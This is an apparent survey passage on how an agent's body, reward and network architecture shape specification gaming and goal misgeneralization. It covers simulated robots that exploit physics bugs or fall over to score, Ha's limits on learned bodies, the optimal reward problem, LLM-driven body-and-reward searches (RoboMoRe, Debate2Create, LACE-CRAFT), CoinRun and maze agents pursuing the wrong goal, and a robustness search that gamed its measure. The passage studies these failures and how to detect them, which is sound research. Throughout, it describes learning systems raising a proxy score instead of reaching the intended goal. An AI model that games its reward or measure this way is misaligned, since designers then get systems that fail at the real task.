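A changeable body can also expose simulator errors that a fixed body would never trigger. In an early soft-robot system by Nick Cheney and others, the simulator took larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search shrank bodies to a few cells, which made the time steps so large that the robots sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes made them vibrate across the floor. The researchers had to raise the minimum body size, recalculate the time steps and increase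 the damping on contact with the ground. Some of Sims's swimming creatures similarly reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts, because the simulator used a simple step-by-step method to calculate motion, and its errors could build up during fast movements.

Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so they can't be used to estimate how often body search goes wrong compared with ordinary training. The stories show only that some exploits depend on being able to change the body.

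### Learning a body within limits

In *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, Ha (2018) let two simulated robots learn some of their own dimensions. One, called Ant, had to move forward on four legs. The other walked on two legs across gently uneven ground or, in a harder version, over hills, obstacles and pits. The search could change 36 leg measurements on Ant, and the length and width of all four leg parts on the two-legged walker. Each measurement could grow or shrink by up to 75%. The number of legs, the motors and the material density stayed the same.

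Each candidate was a single list of numbers containing both the control network's weights and the body's dimensions, so there was no separate inner loop. In every generation, the program drew 192 lists from a probability distribution, scored each one over 16 attempts, and shifted the distribution towards the lists that scored well. The scores in the table are averages over ten runs of each experiment.

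| Task | Fixed body | Learned body | Learned body, with a bonus for small legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,139 | 5,267 | – |
| Two legs, gentle ground | 345 | 354 | 330 |
| Two legs, obstacle course | 300 | 326 | 312 |

Learning the body also saved time. In one run that Ha describes, the walker with a learned body solved the obstacle course in under 1,400 generations, or 12 hours, while the original body took almost 4,600 generations and 40 hours. However, one of the ten learned bodies scored only 292 on this course, below the average for the original body.

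All of these are gains in the stated reward. On gentle ground, the original walker skipped along, while the redesigned one hopped, using its legs like springs. The reward measures only the crossing, so the redesign is an improvement if the designer wanted a quick crossing, but not if they wanted something that walks.

Ha then added a preference for using less material by multiplying the reward by

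$$1 + \log\!\left(\frac{\text{original leg area}}{\text{new leg area}}\right).$$

In the detailed run on gentle ground, the body learned with the bonus had 8% of the original leg area and a walking score of 323. The body learned without it had 33% of the original leg area and scored 359. With natural logarithms, the bonus multiplies the smaller body's reward by about 3.5, to roughly 1,140. The larger body would have earned about 760 under the same bonus. The smaller body therefore earned about 50% more reward, although its walking score was 10% lower.

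The smaller body's score was also much less consistent, with a standard deviation of 68 points over 100 trials, compared with 0.2 for the larger body. Some of its crossings must therefore have gone badly. The combined reward had risen, but a designer who wanted a light robot that crosses every time would not have got one. Legs that small could not complete the obstacle course, where the search settled on legs with 27% of the original area.

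### What the limits prevented

Several dimensions ended at or near the limits even without the bonus. On gentle ground, all four leg widths in the detailed run finished at 25% of their original values, the smallest allowed. Some of Ant's leg parts came within two percentage points of the maximum length. The search had not found a best size for these parts under the reward, and only the limits stopped them from changing further.

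Ha warns that the method may produce unrealistic designs without these limits. When the search could choose dimensions freely, it tended to lengthen the rear legs early in learning, which let the walker tumble farther along the course. A scaling rule that allowed unlimited growth produced an extremely tall walker that fell over and landed at the exit. Sims's tower had used the same trick, in a different simulator and with a different search method. When legs could be at most 1.75 times their original length, no walker could reach the exit by falling.

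The limits therefore blocked the exploit without making the reward a better measure of walking. They worked because the original body was sensible and every permitted body resembled it. They also mean that the search can adjust an existing design but cannot invent a new kind of body, as Ha acknowledges. Ha did not systematically compare narrower and wider limits, so it is unclear how wide they could have been before falling became worthwhile.

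Newer systems combine limits on the body with limits on behaviour. For one crawling task, *Bridging Body and Brain* allows at most 29 body parts and ends an episode if the robot's central part tilts more than 60° or rises above a set height. A toppling tower would therefore earn nothing once it tilted past 60°.

Rules that end an episode early can matter for fixed bodies too. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe researchers who removed the usual rule that stops a simulated humanoid's trial after a fall. The robot dropped to the ground at once and pushed itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the floor. But *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026) found that, among 100 bodies evolved by DERL, the procedure for ending and restarting training episodes changes which ones look best. A rule that keeps out falling towers may therefore also change which of the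 remaining bodies scores best.

### Whether the problem is only in simulators

Building real robots would eliminate only some of these failures. Those of the swimmers and the vibrating robots would disappear, because they depended on errors in the simulated physics. Sims's towers would still succeed because of a flaw in how they were scored, since a real tower also moves sideways as it falls.

A 2002 experiment shows that this can happen without a simulator. Dharna and colleagues recount how Bird and Layzell evolved a circuit on a physical board by switching connections between components such as transistors. They wanted an oscillator that produced a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second, and deliberately left out the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs. The score rewarded any measurable signal, the right frequency, and steadiness over a two-millisecond sample. One circuit scored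 almost perfectly but did not oscillate stably. It had become a radio receiver that used the tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers.

Recent evidence on robot bodies is mainly about designs that fail when built. Wang and colleagues report that this happens often, because simulators leave out factors such as variable friction, motor delays and manufacturing faults. The most direct test is *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), which asked AI coding agents to design small robots from toy-style bricks, motors and sometimes a 3D-printed part, and to write a fixed sequence of motor commands for crossing an obstacle. To pass, a robot had to reach the goal and stay there, upright and intact, for five seconds, which rules out a tower that falls across the line.

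Nehme and colleagues first used a simulator based on public data about the parts. They built 15 robots that had passed in simulation, but none crossed the real obstacle in 44 attempts. Tyres slipped, frames sagged, joints came apart and gears lifted out of place. One type of pin could resist only 4.5 newton-millimetres of torque, while the simulator had assumed 24.5.

Most of these failures look like ordinary modelling errors rather than clever exploits. But a search that keeps only passing designs favours those whose performance the simulator overestimates. If simulated pins are five times as strong as real ones, robots that rely on pins will look better than they are.

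An AI agent then corrected the simulator using physical measurements and videos of the failed robots. Of 86 new designs that passed in the corrected simulator, 57 (66%) also crossed the real course. The share was 77% at the easiest of three difficulty levels and 42% at the hardest. At the two easier levels, 73% of the passing designs crossed the real course at first, and 93% did after the agents watched videos of the failures and redesigned the robots. Physical testing thus removed most of the gap between simulated and real crossings at those levels. It could not have revealed a flaw in the definition of a crossing, because the simulator and the real course used the same goal.

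Zhang held every muscle at a constant length in 119 soft-robot bodies and measured the reward, which provides a check for robots that score without moving themselves. The median reward was close to zero on all three tasks, compared with 6.81 for walking, 1.06 for carrying a box and 3.62 for going down steps when trained controllers moved the muscles. The typical body therefore did not earn its score by falling, as a rigid tower would. Some bodies may still be exceptions, and the check might miss a creature like Krcah's, which needed a kick to start its somersault.

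## Searching for a body and a reward together

The searches in the last two sections changed the body but kept the reward fixed. A different body may learn best from a different reward, even if the original reward correctly represented the designer's goal. Between 2009 and 2011, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg studied why this can happen in their work on the optimal reward problem.

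### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Designers usually give a reward two jobs: it guides the agent's learning, and it measures how well the agent has done. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by thinking of evolution as the designer. What counts in evolution is how many descendants an animal leaves, but the animal itself learns from more immediate signals, such as the taste of food. For an agent with a given form $m$, the optimal reward is

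$$r^*(m) = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; G(m,\, \pi_{m,r}),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of available rewards and $G$, as before, is success on the intended goal. The set includes the designer's own goal written as a reward, so the best choice is never worse than that. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, conjecture that another reward can do better only if the agent is limited in some way. An agent without limits would already get the most out of the designer's own reward.

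Their first experiment uses a simulated bird on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and a worm lies at one of the dead ends. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the designer's reward is one point per worm. The bird learns how its actions change its surroundings and then plans a fixed number of steps ahead. This planning depth is part of its form.

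The longest trip between two dead ends takes six moves. Eating takes a seventh step, and the point arrives on the eighth. A bird that plans eight steps ahead can therefore always foresee a reward. If it plans only three steps ahead, it often predicts zero points for every action and picks one at random. Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a second source of reward:

$$r(s,a) = \beta_E\,\phi_E(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right).$$

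Here $\phi_E$ is 1 just after the bird has eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took action $a$ in situation $s$. The bird gets half of $\beta_c$ for repeating an action it last took there two steps ago, and 95% for one it last took there 20 steps ago. This encourages the bird to explore the corridors systematically.

The researchers tuned the two weights separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9, scoring each pair of weights only by the number of worms eaten. At depth 0, the bird acted randomly under any reward. At depths 8 and 9, the designer's reward was the best possible. At depths 1 to 7, the tuned reward helped a lot, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning.

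In a second experiment, the bird could plan ahead without limit but could see a worm only when standing on the same square. It also could not remember where it had already looked.

| Bird | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 6.0 |
| Designer's reward | 0.009 |
| Best reward found | 74.5 |
| No limits, designer's goal | 115.3 |

With the designer's reward, the bird ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than it would have found by acting at random. It probably kept returning to the place where it had last eaten, the one place where the next worm never appears. The best reward gave a weight of 0.989 to neglected actions and only 0.147 to eating.

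That reward would work badly for a bird without these limits. The bird could earn up to 0.989 at every step by doing something it had not done lately, and only 0.147 for a worm, so it would have little reason to take the shortest route to food. Sorg and colleagues did not try this combination, but it shows how changing an agent's form can turn a good reward into a poor one. A better planner follows the stated reward more closely, including the parts added only to compensate for poor planning.

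Two other experiments suggest that a good reward can depend more on the agent's limits than on its surroundings. The agent's model of the world was wrong about a dark room in one maze and about a strong fan in another. In both mazes, the best reward penalised places where the agent's predictions had failed, so the agent took a longer but more reliable route. With the reward tuned for the dark room, the agent collected 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps in the windy maze, compared with 80.6 with the reward tuned for that maze and 33.5 with the designer's reward.

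However, changing an agent's form does not always require changing its reward. In the last experiment, an agent had to swing up a two-jointed pendulum, and the researchers varied how finely the agent divided the possible angles and speeds. Nearly the same reward, based on the height of the pendulum's tip, was best at every resolution. From many starting resolutions, improving the reward helped more than improving the resolution. Sorg and colleagues wrote down the problem of choosing the reward and the agent's other settings together, but considered it intractable and searched only over rewards.

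Later methods made that search more practical. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) adjusts the reward gradually while the agent is running. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) combines a designer's main reward with rough hints about how to earn it. Its outer loop scores the trained policy on the main reward alone, so it can reduce the weight of a misleading hint to zero, but it can't correct a bad main reward. The optimal reward problem likewise assumes that the designer can measure success correctly and only needs to find the best way to train for it.

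### Two bodies and two ways of moving

Iidealized the cleaning robot's scores in the first section so that changing only the body or only the reward made things worse. Fang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation before building RoboMoRe, their system for searching over bodies and rewards together. They tested two four-legged robots, one bulky with short legs and the other slender with long legs. They added a bonus to the standard reward, either for spinning, which encouraged rolling, or for bouncing, which encouraged jumping. The table gives the distance covered, with distance divided by body volume in brackets.

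| | Rolling reward | Jumping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short legs | 109 (289) | 37 (110) |
| Long legs | 5 (125) | 60 (1,458) |

Suppose a designer wants distance and starts with long legs and the jumping reward. Changing only the legs lowers the distance from 60 to 37, and changing only the reward lowers it to 5, but changing both raises it to 109. Now suppose the designer wants distance per unit of volume and starts with a short-legged roller, which scores 289. Changing either the legs or the reward alone lowers the score, so a designer who changes one at a time never finds the long-legged jumper, which scores 1,458.

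These are only four combinations, which the researchers picked to illustrate the point. They show that the trap can occur, but not how often.

### How RoboMoRe searches

RoboMoRe's language model, GPT-4-turbo, receives a description of the task, the simulator's code without its reward function, and the robot's structure file without its dimensions. It then writes new dimensions or a new reward function as code.

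The coarse stage produces 25 bodies and five rewards. After the first body and the first reward, the model is prompted to make each new one quite different from all the earlier ones. Every body is trained with every reward, which makes 125 pairs. For the four-legged robot Ant, prompting for variety raised the average score at this stage from 137 to 487, while random designs averaged 13.

The fine stage starts from the best 5% of pairs. For each pair, the language model uses earlier designs and their scores to propose a new body, which trains with the current reward. If the score improves, the new body replaces the old one. The model then proposes a new reward for the current body, and the two steps alternate until neither improves the score. Because this stage changes one part at a time, it can get stuck like the designer above. The coarse stage reduces that risk by providing several different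 starting points.

The best pair of body and reward for Ant shows how far a useful training reward can differ from the task. The robot was supposed to move forward as fast as possible, but the reward also gave it credit for drifting sideways at a speed of 0.5. The language model had added this term to encourage agility.

### Results on eight tasks

Four of the tasks use Ant. One has it run in its standard form, one doubles its motor power, one puts it on desert terrain, and one has it jump instead of run. The other tasks use a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah, a swimmer and a two-legged walker. Fang and colleagues compared RoboMoRe with the standard human-made designs and three automated methods. Bayesian optimisation chooses each trial using a statistical model of earlier ones, Eureka uses a language model to search over rewards, and the third method is a version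 of Eureka that searches over bodies.

RoboMoRe came first in all eight tasks on its fixed measure, which is distance or jump height divided by body volume, but in only three when distance or height was not divided by volume.

| Task | Score per volume: human design | Score per volume: RoboMoRe | Distance or height: human design | Distance or height: RoboMoRe | Best distance or height, any method |
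|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 68 | 31,038 | 12.4 | 165.2 | 390.1 |
| Ant, doubled power | 26 | 32,657 | 4.8 | 70.3 | 70.3 |
| Ant, desert | 30 | 36,996 | 5.4 | 39.6 | 100.5 |
| Ant, jumping | 7 | 903 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Hopper | 434 | 3,777 | 6.9 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Half-Cheetah | 11,975 | 495,374 | 253.7 | 135.7 | 257.6 |
| Swimmer | 19 | 57,627 | 2.0 | 109.4 | 109.4 |
| Walker | 170 | 6,666 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

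RoboMoRe was not searching for the greatest distance, so comparing distances alone is a little unfair to it, but the comparison shows how much of the improvement came from shrinking the robots. Ant's score rose 455-fold because the robot went 13 times as far with a body about 34 times smaller. The walker's score rose 39-fold although it did not go as far as the human design.

Fang and colleagues tested what each half of the search contributed by turning off one half at a time. The joint search beat the search over rewards alone in all eight tasks, by factors from 1.4 to about 1,400. It beat the search over bodies alone in seven. The gain over body search ranged from 18% to a little more than double in the five running and hopping tasks among those seven, but was only 6% for the walker. Body search alone did marginally better for the swimmer.

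The jumping task was an exception. Searching over bodies alone raised the score only from 6.1 to 6.3. Searching over rewards alone raised it to 279, and the joint search raised it to 396. The standard Ant reward is for moving forward. If the body search used that reward here, that would explain why better bodies hardly helped.

A joint search also tries more candidates. Twenty-five bodies and five rewards make 125 pairs, while a search with a fixed reward has only 25 candidates and one with a fixed body has only five. Unless the narrower searches get extra candidates, some of the joint search's lead comes from this difference. Fang and colleagues noticed that bodies that did well with the standard reward often did well with others, and that poor bodies rarely improved. Complete reversals like the one between the two Ants may therefore be uncommon.

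### Swapping the bodies and rewards

A more direct test is to take the body and reward found by a joint search and try each without the other. *Debate2Create* (Qiu and Cygan, 2025) did this for five of the same kinds of robot. In its search, one language model proposes bodies, and another criticises them and writes rewards. Four more comment on the best robot's speed, stability, energy use and novelty, but their comments do not affect its score. Each search trains 80 pairs of body and reward over five rounds.

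The score adds up the robot's distance from its starting point at every time step. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Body | Reward | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 14,886 | 21,251 | 4,183 | 926 | 9,596 |
| Original | New | 17,402 | 22,195 | 5,383 | 904 | 11,027 |
| New | Original | 42,773 | 26,266 | 3,677 | 9,379 | 10,552 |
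| New | New | 47,084 | 28,517 | 6,257 | 8,639 | 13,062 |

The new body and new reward together did best in four of the five tasks. For Ant, the new body alone accounted for 87% of the gain. Hopper is the clearest case of a reward that suits one body but not another, because the new body did worse than the original under the original reward but better under the new one. With both changes, Hopper scored 1,380 more than the 4,877 it would have scored if their separate effects had simply added up.

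Qiu and Cygan report a bonus of this kind in every task except Swimmer, where the new body did better with the original reward. The training runs varied so much that only Hopper's bonus and Swimmer's loss are clearly distinguishable from chance. None of the five tasks contains the full trap, either. In each one, a designer who already had the new body and reward could have reached the best combination one change at a time, raising the score with each change, though in Hopper they would have had to change the reward first.

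Qiu and Cygan also compared their system with separate searches for rewards and bodies. Eureka, which kept the original bodies, did not beat the original reward on average in any task. But the table shows that Eureka missed better rewards for at least four of those bodies. Bayesian optimisation, which kept the original rewards, reached 2.5 times the original score for Ant, compared with 3.2 times for the joint search. For Hopper and Walker, it produced bodies that apparently could not stand. Both comparisons depend on how good each search method is, as well as on whether it can change the body, the reward or both.

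### A newer system that reuses what robots have learned

To avoid training every pair from scratch, *LACE-CRAFT* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts six new pairs in each round after the first with the controller of the best robot so far. That robot also continues training with its existing body and reward, and the highest scorer goes on to the next round. All the bodies have the same joints and sensors, so the old controller can run on the new ones, though it may not control them well.

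With 30 new pairs per search, the system scored 6% to 92% higher than the researchers' own run of Debate2Create, which also used 30 pairs. In the Ant search they describe in detail, a new pair won the second round, but further training of that robot won the third and fourth, so part of the final score came from longer training. The original Ant scored less than half as much, but it had only a single training budget.

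When Wen and colleagues ran their method without the inherited controllers, scores fell in all five tasks, by more than half for Swimmer. They did not test a search over bodies alone or rewards alone, so their results give little evidence of the value of changing both. Their run of Debate2Create raised Ant's score by only about 21%, while Qiu and Cygan reported a roughly threefold gain with 80 pairs.

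### The measure that picks the winner

All three systems choose the winning body and reward by a fixed measure. That measure is itself a proxy, and a joint search has more ways to exploit it than a search over bodies alone. Standard rewards for these robots often include penalties for effort and bonuses for staying upright. A joint search can drop any of these terms that lower the score on the fixed measure, while a search over bodies alone keeps them.

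Under Fang and colleagues' measure, for example, a robot that shrinks to a tenth of its volume and travels a fifth as far doubles its score. The researchers report distances as well as scores, so the trade-off is visible, but none of the three groups tested what a joint search does with a deliberately faulty measure.

The choice of measure may also explain why papers on these systems report conflicting results about each other's designs. When Qiu and Cygan scored RoboMoRe's designs by distance from the start over time, the designs did worse than the original robots in four of five tasks and scored zero on Walker. Qiu and Cygan also used a different simulator and different training settings, so the change of measure may not be the only reason.

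Qiu and Cygan came closest to checking a measure against something else, comparing it with the standard reward for each robot using 1,200 training runs per task. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.61, and the robot ranked first by their measure was, on average, in the top 4% by the standard reward. But the two top-ten lists shared only one robot on average, and none for Swimmer or Walker. A search keeps only robots from the very top, where the two measures disagreed most about which ones to choose. The standard reward is also a proxy, so we can't tell from the comparison which list is closer to what a designer would want. Qiu and Cygan warn that a fixed measure reduces the risk of exploitation but doesn't remove it.

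Wen and colleagues' version of the measure is flawed because, for four of the five robots, it includes height in the distance from the starting point. A walker with its torso almost 2 metres up could score nearly 2,000 in a 1,000-step episode just by standing still, about a fifth of what the original walker earned by walking. Including height makes almost no difference to the winning walker's score, since it was more than 18 metres from the start on average. The measure is also the same in every direction, so running backwards earns as much as running forwards.

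Wen and colleagues also built a four-legged robot, using a related process that starts from generated 3D shapes. It walked indoors, but they did not compare its performance with the simulation's. They had not simulated the strength of the printed parts, and thin connections tended to break. A measure that divides distance by volume favours thin parts, and a simulator with unbreakable limbs would not show that those parts are too weak.

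## How network architecture affects which goal is learned

The searches in the previous section changed the reward to suit the body. But even a correct reward can fit two different goals during training. The architecture of the agent's neural network, which is part of its form, may help determine which goal the agent learns.

### A correct reward that fits two goals

The agent that ran past the coin, described in the first section, is the best-known case. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained it on 100,000 randomly generated levels of CoinRun, a game with monsters and other obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so running to the end earned as much reward as looking for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in tests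 where the coin was moved.

Experiments in mazes gave similar results. A simulated mouse that had always found its cheese in the top right corner during training went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In a second maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent couldn't use position to find it. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward was the same for both goals.

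These are early results, and all the game and maze agents used the same type of convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns in every part of an image and had no memory of earlier images. The experiments therefore can't show whether another architecture would have learned the intended goal. However, Langosco and colleagues argued that the outcome depends mostly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to favor some rules over others when several fit the data.

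Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that the reward can leave the choice open even when the two goals sometimes conflict in training. Suppose they call for different behaviour in a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels, and scale the total reward in each level to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, it can stop at this one whenever

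$$\alpha \le \varepsilon.$$

One proposed remedy is to keep choosing training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, so that it trains more often on levels where the intended goal and the wrong one conflict. In experiments testing this remedy, the wrong goal became less common but did not disappear. The remedy changes how the agent is trained without changing its network.

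One of the CoinRun tests suggests that architecture and training levels together don't determine a single goal. The agent's network had shared convolutional layers that fed two branches, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made that wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 trials where it reached the wall. So the actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

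Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making mistakes, and further analysis suggested that this state did not represent the coin at all.

### Why agents preferred colour to shape

The choice of the yellow gem looked like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out where this preference came from. They first noticed that, in the original test, shrinking the image for the agent made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. So they built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects in pure colours, which also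 cut the training time per agent from 40 GPU hours to 40 minutes.

The first 100 agents learned to find a yellow line and differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. The researchers then tested each agent in 1,000 mazes. Most still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green instead of red.

This happens because the network receives the image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Pure yellow is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue one, so in training an agent can detect the yellow line perfectly using either the red or the green grid alone. An agent that uses only the green grid will also respond to a green line, but it can't see a red line on a black background. An agent that uses only the red grid will do the opposite.

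Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with 100 new agents in mazes with black backgrounds. When choosing between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. The agents' preferences between these two lines explained 56% of the variation in their preferences between the yellow gem and the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came from an arbitrary choice of colour channel that could change with the seed.

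The channel explanation is incomplete. Another 100 agents learned to find a red line on a black background, which is visible in only one grid. When offered a yellow line or a red gem, they again split about evenly, and the researchers could not say why. As a rare exception, one of 512 agents trained to find a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

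### How many agents a comparison needs

Variation between agents with the same architecture makes it easy to mistake luck for an effect of architecture. Suppose 50% of agents with network A prefer colour, and 70% of agents with network B do. A researcher who trains one of each has a 35% chance of finding the colour preference only in B, a 15% chance of finding it only in A, and a 50% chance of seeing no difference. Testing each agent in thousands more mazes doesn't help, because it only measures the same two agents more precisely.

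For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the researcher needs about 93 agents of each kind. This takes about 7,400 GPU hours with the original maze and 124 with the simplified one. Detecting rare behaviour requires more agents. If one agent in 500 learns an odd goal, a sample of 100 has only an 18% chance of including one, and it takes about 1,500 agents to raise that chance to 95%.

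In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 maze agents with convolutional networks to find objects of a given colour and shape, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 combinations. In their main comparison, shape influenced the choices more than colour did, which they attribute to a known bias of convolutional networks. The agents that preferred the yellow gem showed the opposite tendency, but they had convolutional networks too, so convolution alone can't explain both results. The two sets of mazes also differed in image size, colours and objects.

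Brown and Young used a single architecture and one seed per agent, though they note that their many training sequences serve a similar purpose to extra seeds. They found that agents trained on one object and then another kept some of their preference for the first. A comparison of architectures would therefore also have to keep the training order the same.

### Learning several candidate rewards

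When two goals fit the training data, another approach is to identify both and ask a person which is right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) did this in *CoinRun* with a proprietary method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward. ACE compared images from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end of the level and one for reaching the coin. A person looked at an example of each and picked the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on that learned reward.

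| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mix of rightward moves and jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The first row is the baseline for the others, because an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it more than half the time. Standard training adds less than 4 percentage points to that rate, and ACE with human help adds about 16.

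The method changes the objective but not the policy's architecture. Some of the gain may have come from extra practice in the new levels, since the standard agent had none. But the agent also turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind, which is hard to explain by practice at avoiding monsters. CoinRun was also a favourable case because it had two obvious candidate goals, one of which was right. In a more complicated task, the intended goal might not be among the candidates.

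### Behaviour that comes from structure alone

If architecture can influence which goal an agent learns, it must be able to produce some behaviour by itself. *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (Gaier and Ha, 2019) tested how much behaviour it can produce by searching for networks that work without training their weights. The search starts with a few connections between inputs and outputs, then adds units or connections, or changes the function that a unit applies to its input.

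To score a network, the program runs the task with every connection set to the same value, using six values from −2 to 2. A network scores well only if its wiring works across the whole range. The search also usually favours networks with fewer connections, so the resulting networks are small enough to read as diagrams.

The table compares the best networks with conventional ones on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart after swinging it upright, walking on two legs, and driving a car around a track. The scores are average rewards over 100 trials.

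| Task and network | Separate random weights | One shared random weight | Best shared weight | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, evolved | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Pole, conventional | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walking, evolved | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walking, conventional | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Driving, evolved | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Driving, conventional | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

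The network for the pole swings it up through the way it is wired. Some connections push the cart back towards the middle of the track whenever it strays, while one unit pushes hardest when the pole is still. These opposing influences jerk the cart back and forth until the pole swings up. The mechanism depends on how the signals relate to each other, so it still works when the shared weight changes. It fails when each connection gets its own random weight, mainly because the signs no longer match.

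The approach also works to some extent outside control tasks. On a standard set of handwritten digits, one evolved network classified 82% correctly on average with a random shared weight, and about 92% when its predictions with several weight values were combined by vote. A related study, *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), kept each weight at its own random value and searched for a good subset of connections in a standard network. That subset suits only those particular weights, so choosing connections can have much the same effect as training weights.

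Gaier and Ha's results show that a network's structure can encode behaviour, but not that it determines a trained agent's goal. The search selected the wiring by the stated reward, so the reward also shaped these networks, though through the search instead of weight training. Once the researchers trained all the weights, the evolved and conventional networks scored almost the same. Two agents with equal scores might still behave differently when the task changes, as the maze agents did, but Gaier and Ha did not test that.

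### A search for networks that resist attack

Architecture searches can also select for properties other than ordinary performance, such as resistance to adversarial inputs, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Earlier searches for resistant networks, such as the one in *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019), trained their candidates on such images during the search, which makes it hard to tell how much of the resistance comes from the architecture. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) used only ordinary training during its search, so that any resistance would have to come from the architecture.

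They scored each network by

$$F = \frac{17\,C A}{C + 16A},$$

where $C$ is the share of ordinary images it classifies correctly, and $A$ is the share of those that it still classifies correctly under attack. Ordinary accuracy matters much more in this formula. The best network had $C = 87\%$ and $A = 33\%$, and doubling its resistance would have raised $F$ only from 0.80 to about 0.86.

In preliminary runs, the search exploited the measure. Because $A$ counts only images that the network first gets right, a network that gives nearly every image the same label can look very resistant on the few it labels correctly. The researchers had to add a rule penalising such networks. This is the same kind of failure as the falling towers, except that the search was varying a network's structure instead of a body.

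The search also used a weak attack, which changes the image in a single step, while stronger attacks take many small steps. Valentim and colleagues chose it because a stronger attack would have reduced nearly every candidate's score to zero, leaving the search no basis for choosing among them. They then retrained both the winner and the search's human-chosen starting design ten times each. The figures under attack are values of $A$.

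| Training and test | Starting design | Evolved design |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 95.55% | 93.47% |
| Ordinary training, one-step attack | 39.73% | 47.88% |
| Ordinary training, 20-step attack | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| Training on attacked images, no attack | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| Training on attacked images, strongest attack | 47.13% | 40.40% |

The evolved design scored better on the measure used to select it but had almost no resistance to a more persistent attacker. After training on attacked images, it did worse than the design it came from. It beat that design, 70.98% to 60.79%, against strong attacks that limit the change to the image in a different way, so the search may have found something useful that its score did not measure. The evolved network is also about eight times larger, and the researchers suspect that it needed more training. But for the threat they set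 out to defend against, the search raised the score without bringing the network closer to the goal. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a line of such searches, and each would be worth checking with a stronger attack.

### Evidence on architecture and learned features

Recent studies come closer to the original question, though most use networks that learn to label data instead of agents that act. For these networks, the equivalent of running to the end of the level is relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but not elsewhere.

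In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the activation function, which each unit in a network applies to its input. Most networks use a fixed one, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU networks tend to learn simple rules, which makes them prone to simple shortcuts. The researchers instead used a search that could freely set the function's value at about 50 points. An inner loop trained a network with one version of the function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve results on separate data. Each round started with new random weights so that the function couldn't adapt to one particular set of starting weights.

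In tasks with shortcuts, different learned functions led networks to use different features of the images. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that changing a small part of the architecture can change which of several predictive features a network uses. However, the outer loop needs data that favours the right feature, and a designer who has such data could also train the network on it. Training on a few levels with moved coins, for example, largely corrected the CoinRun agent.

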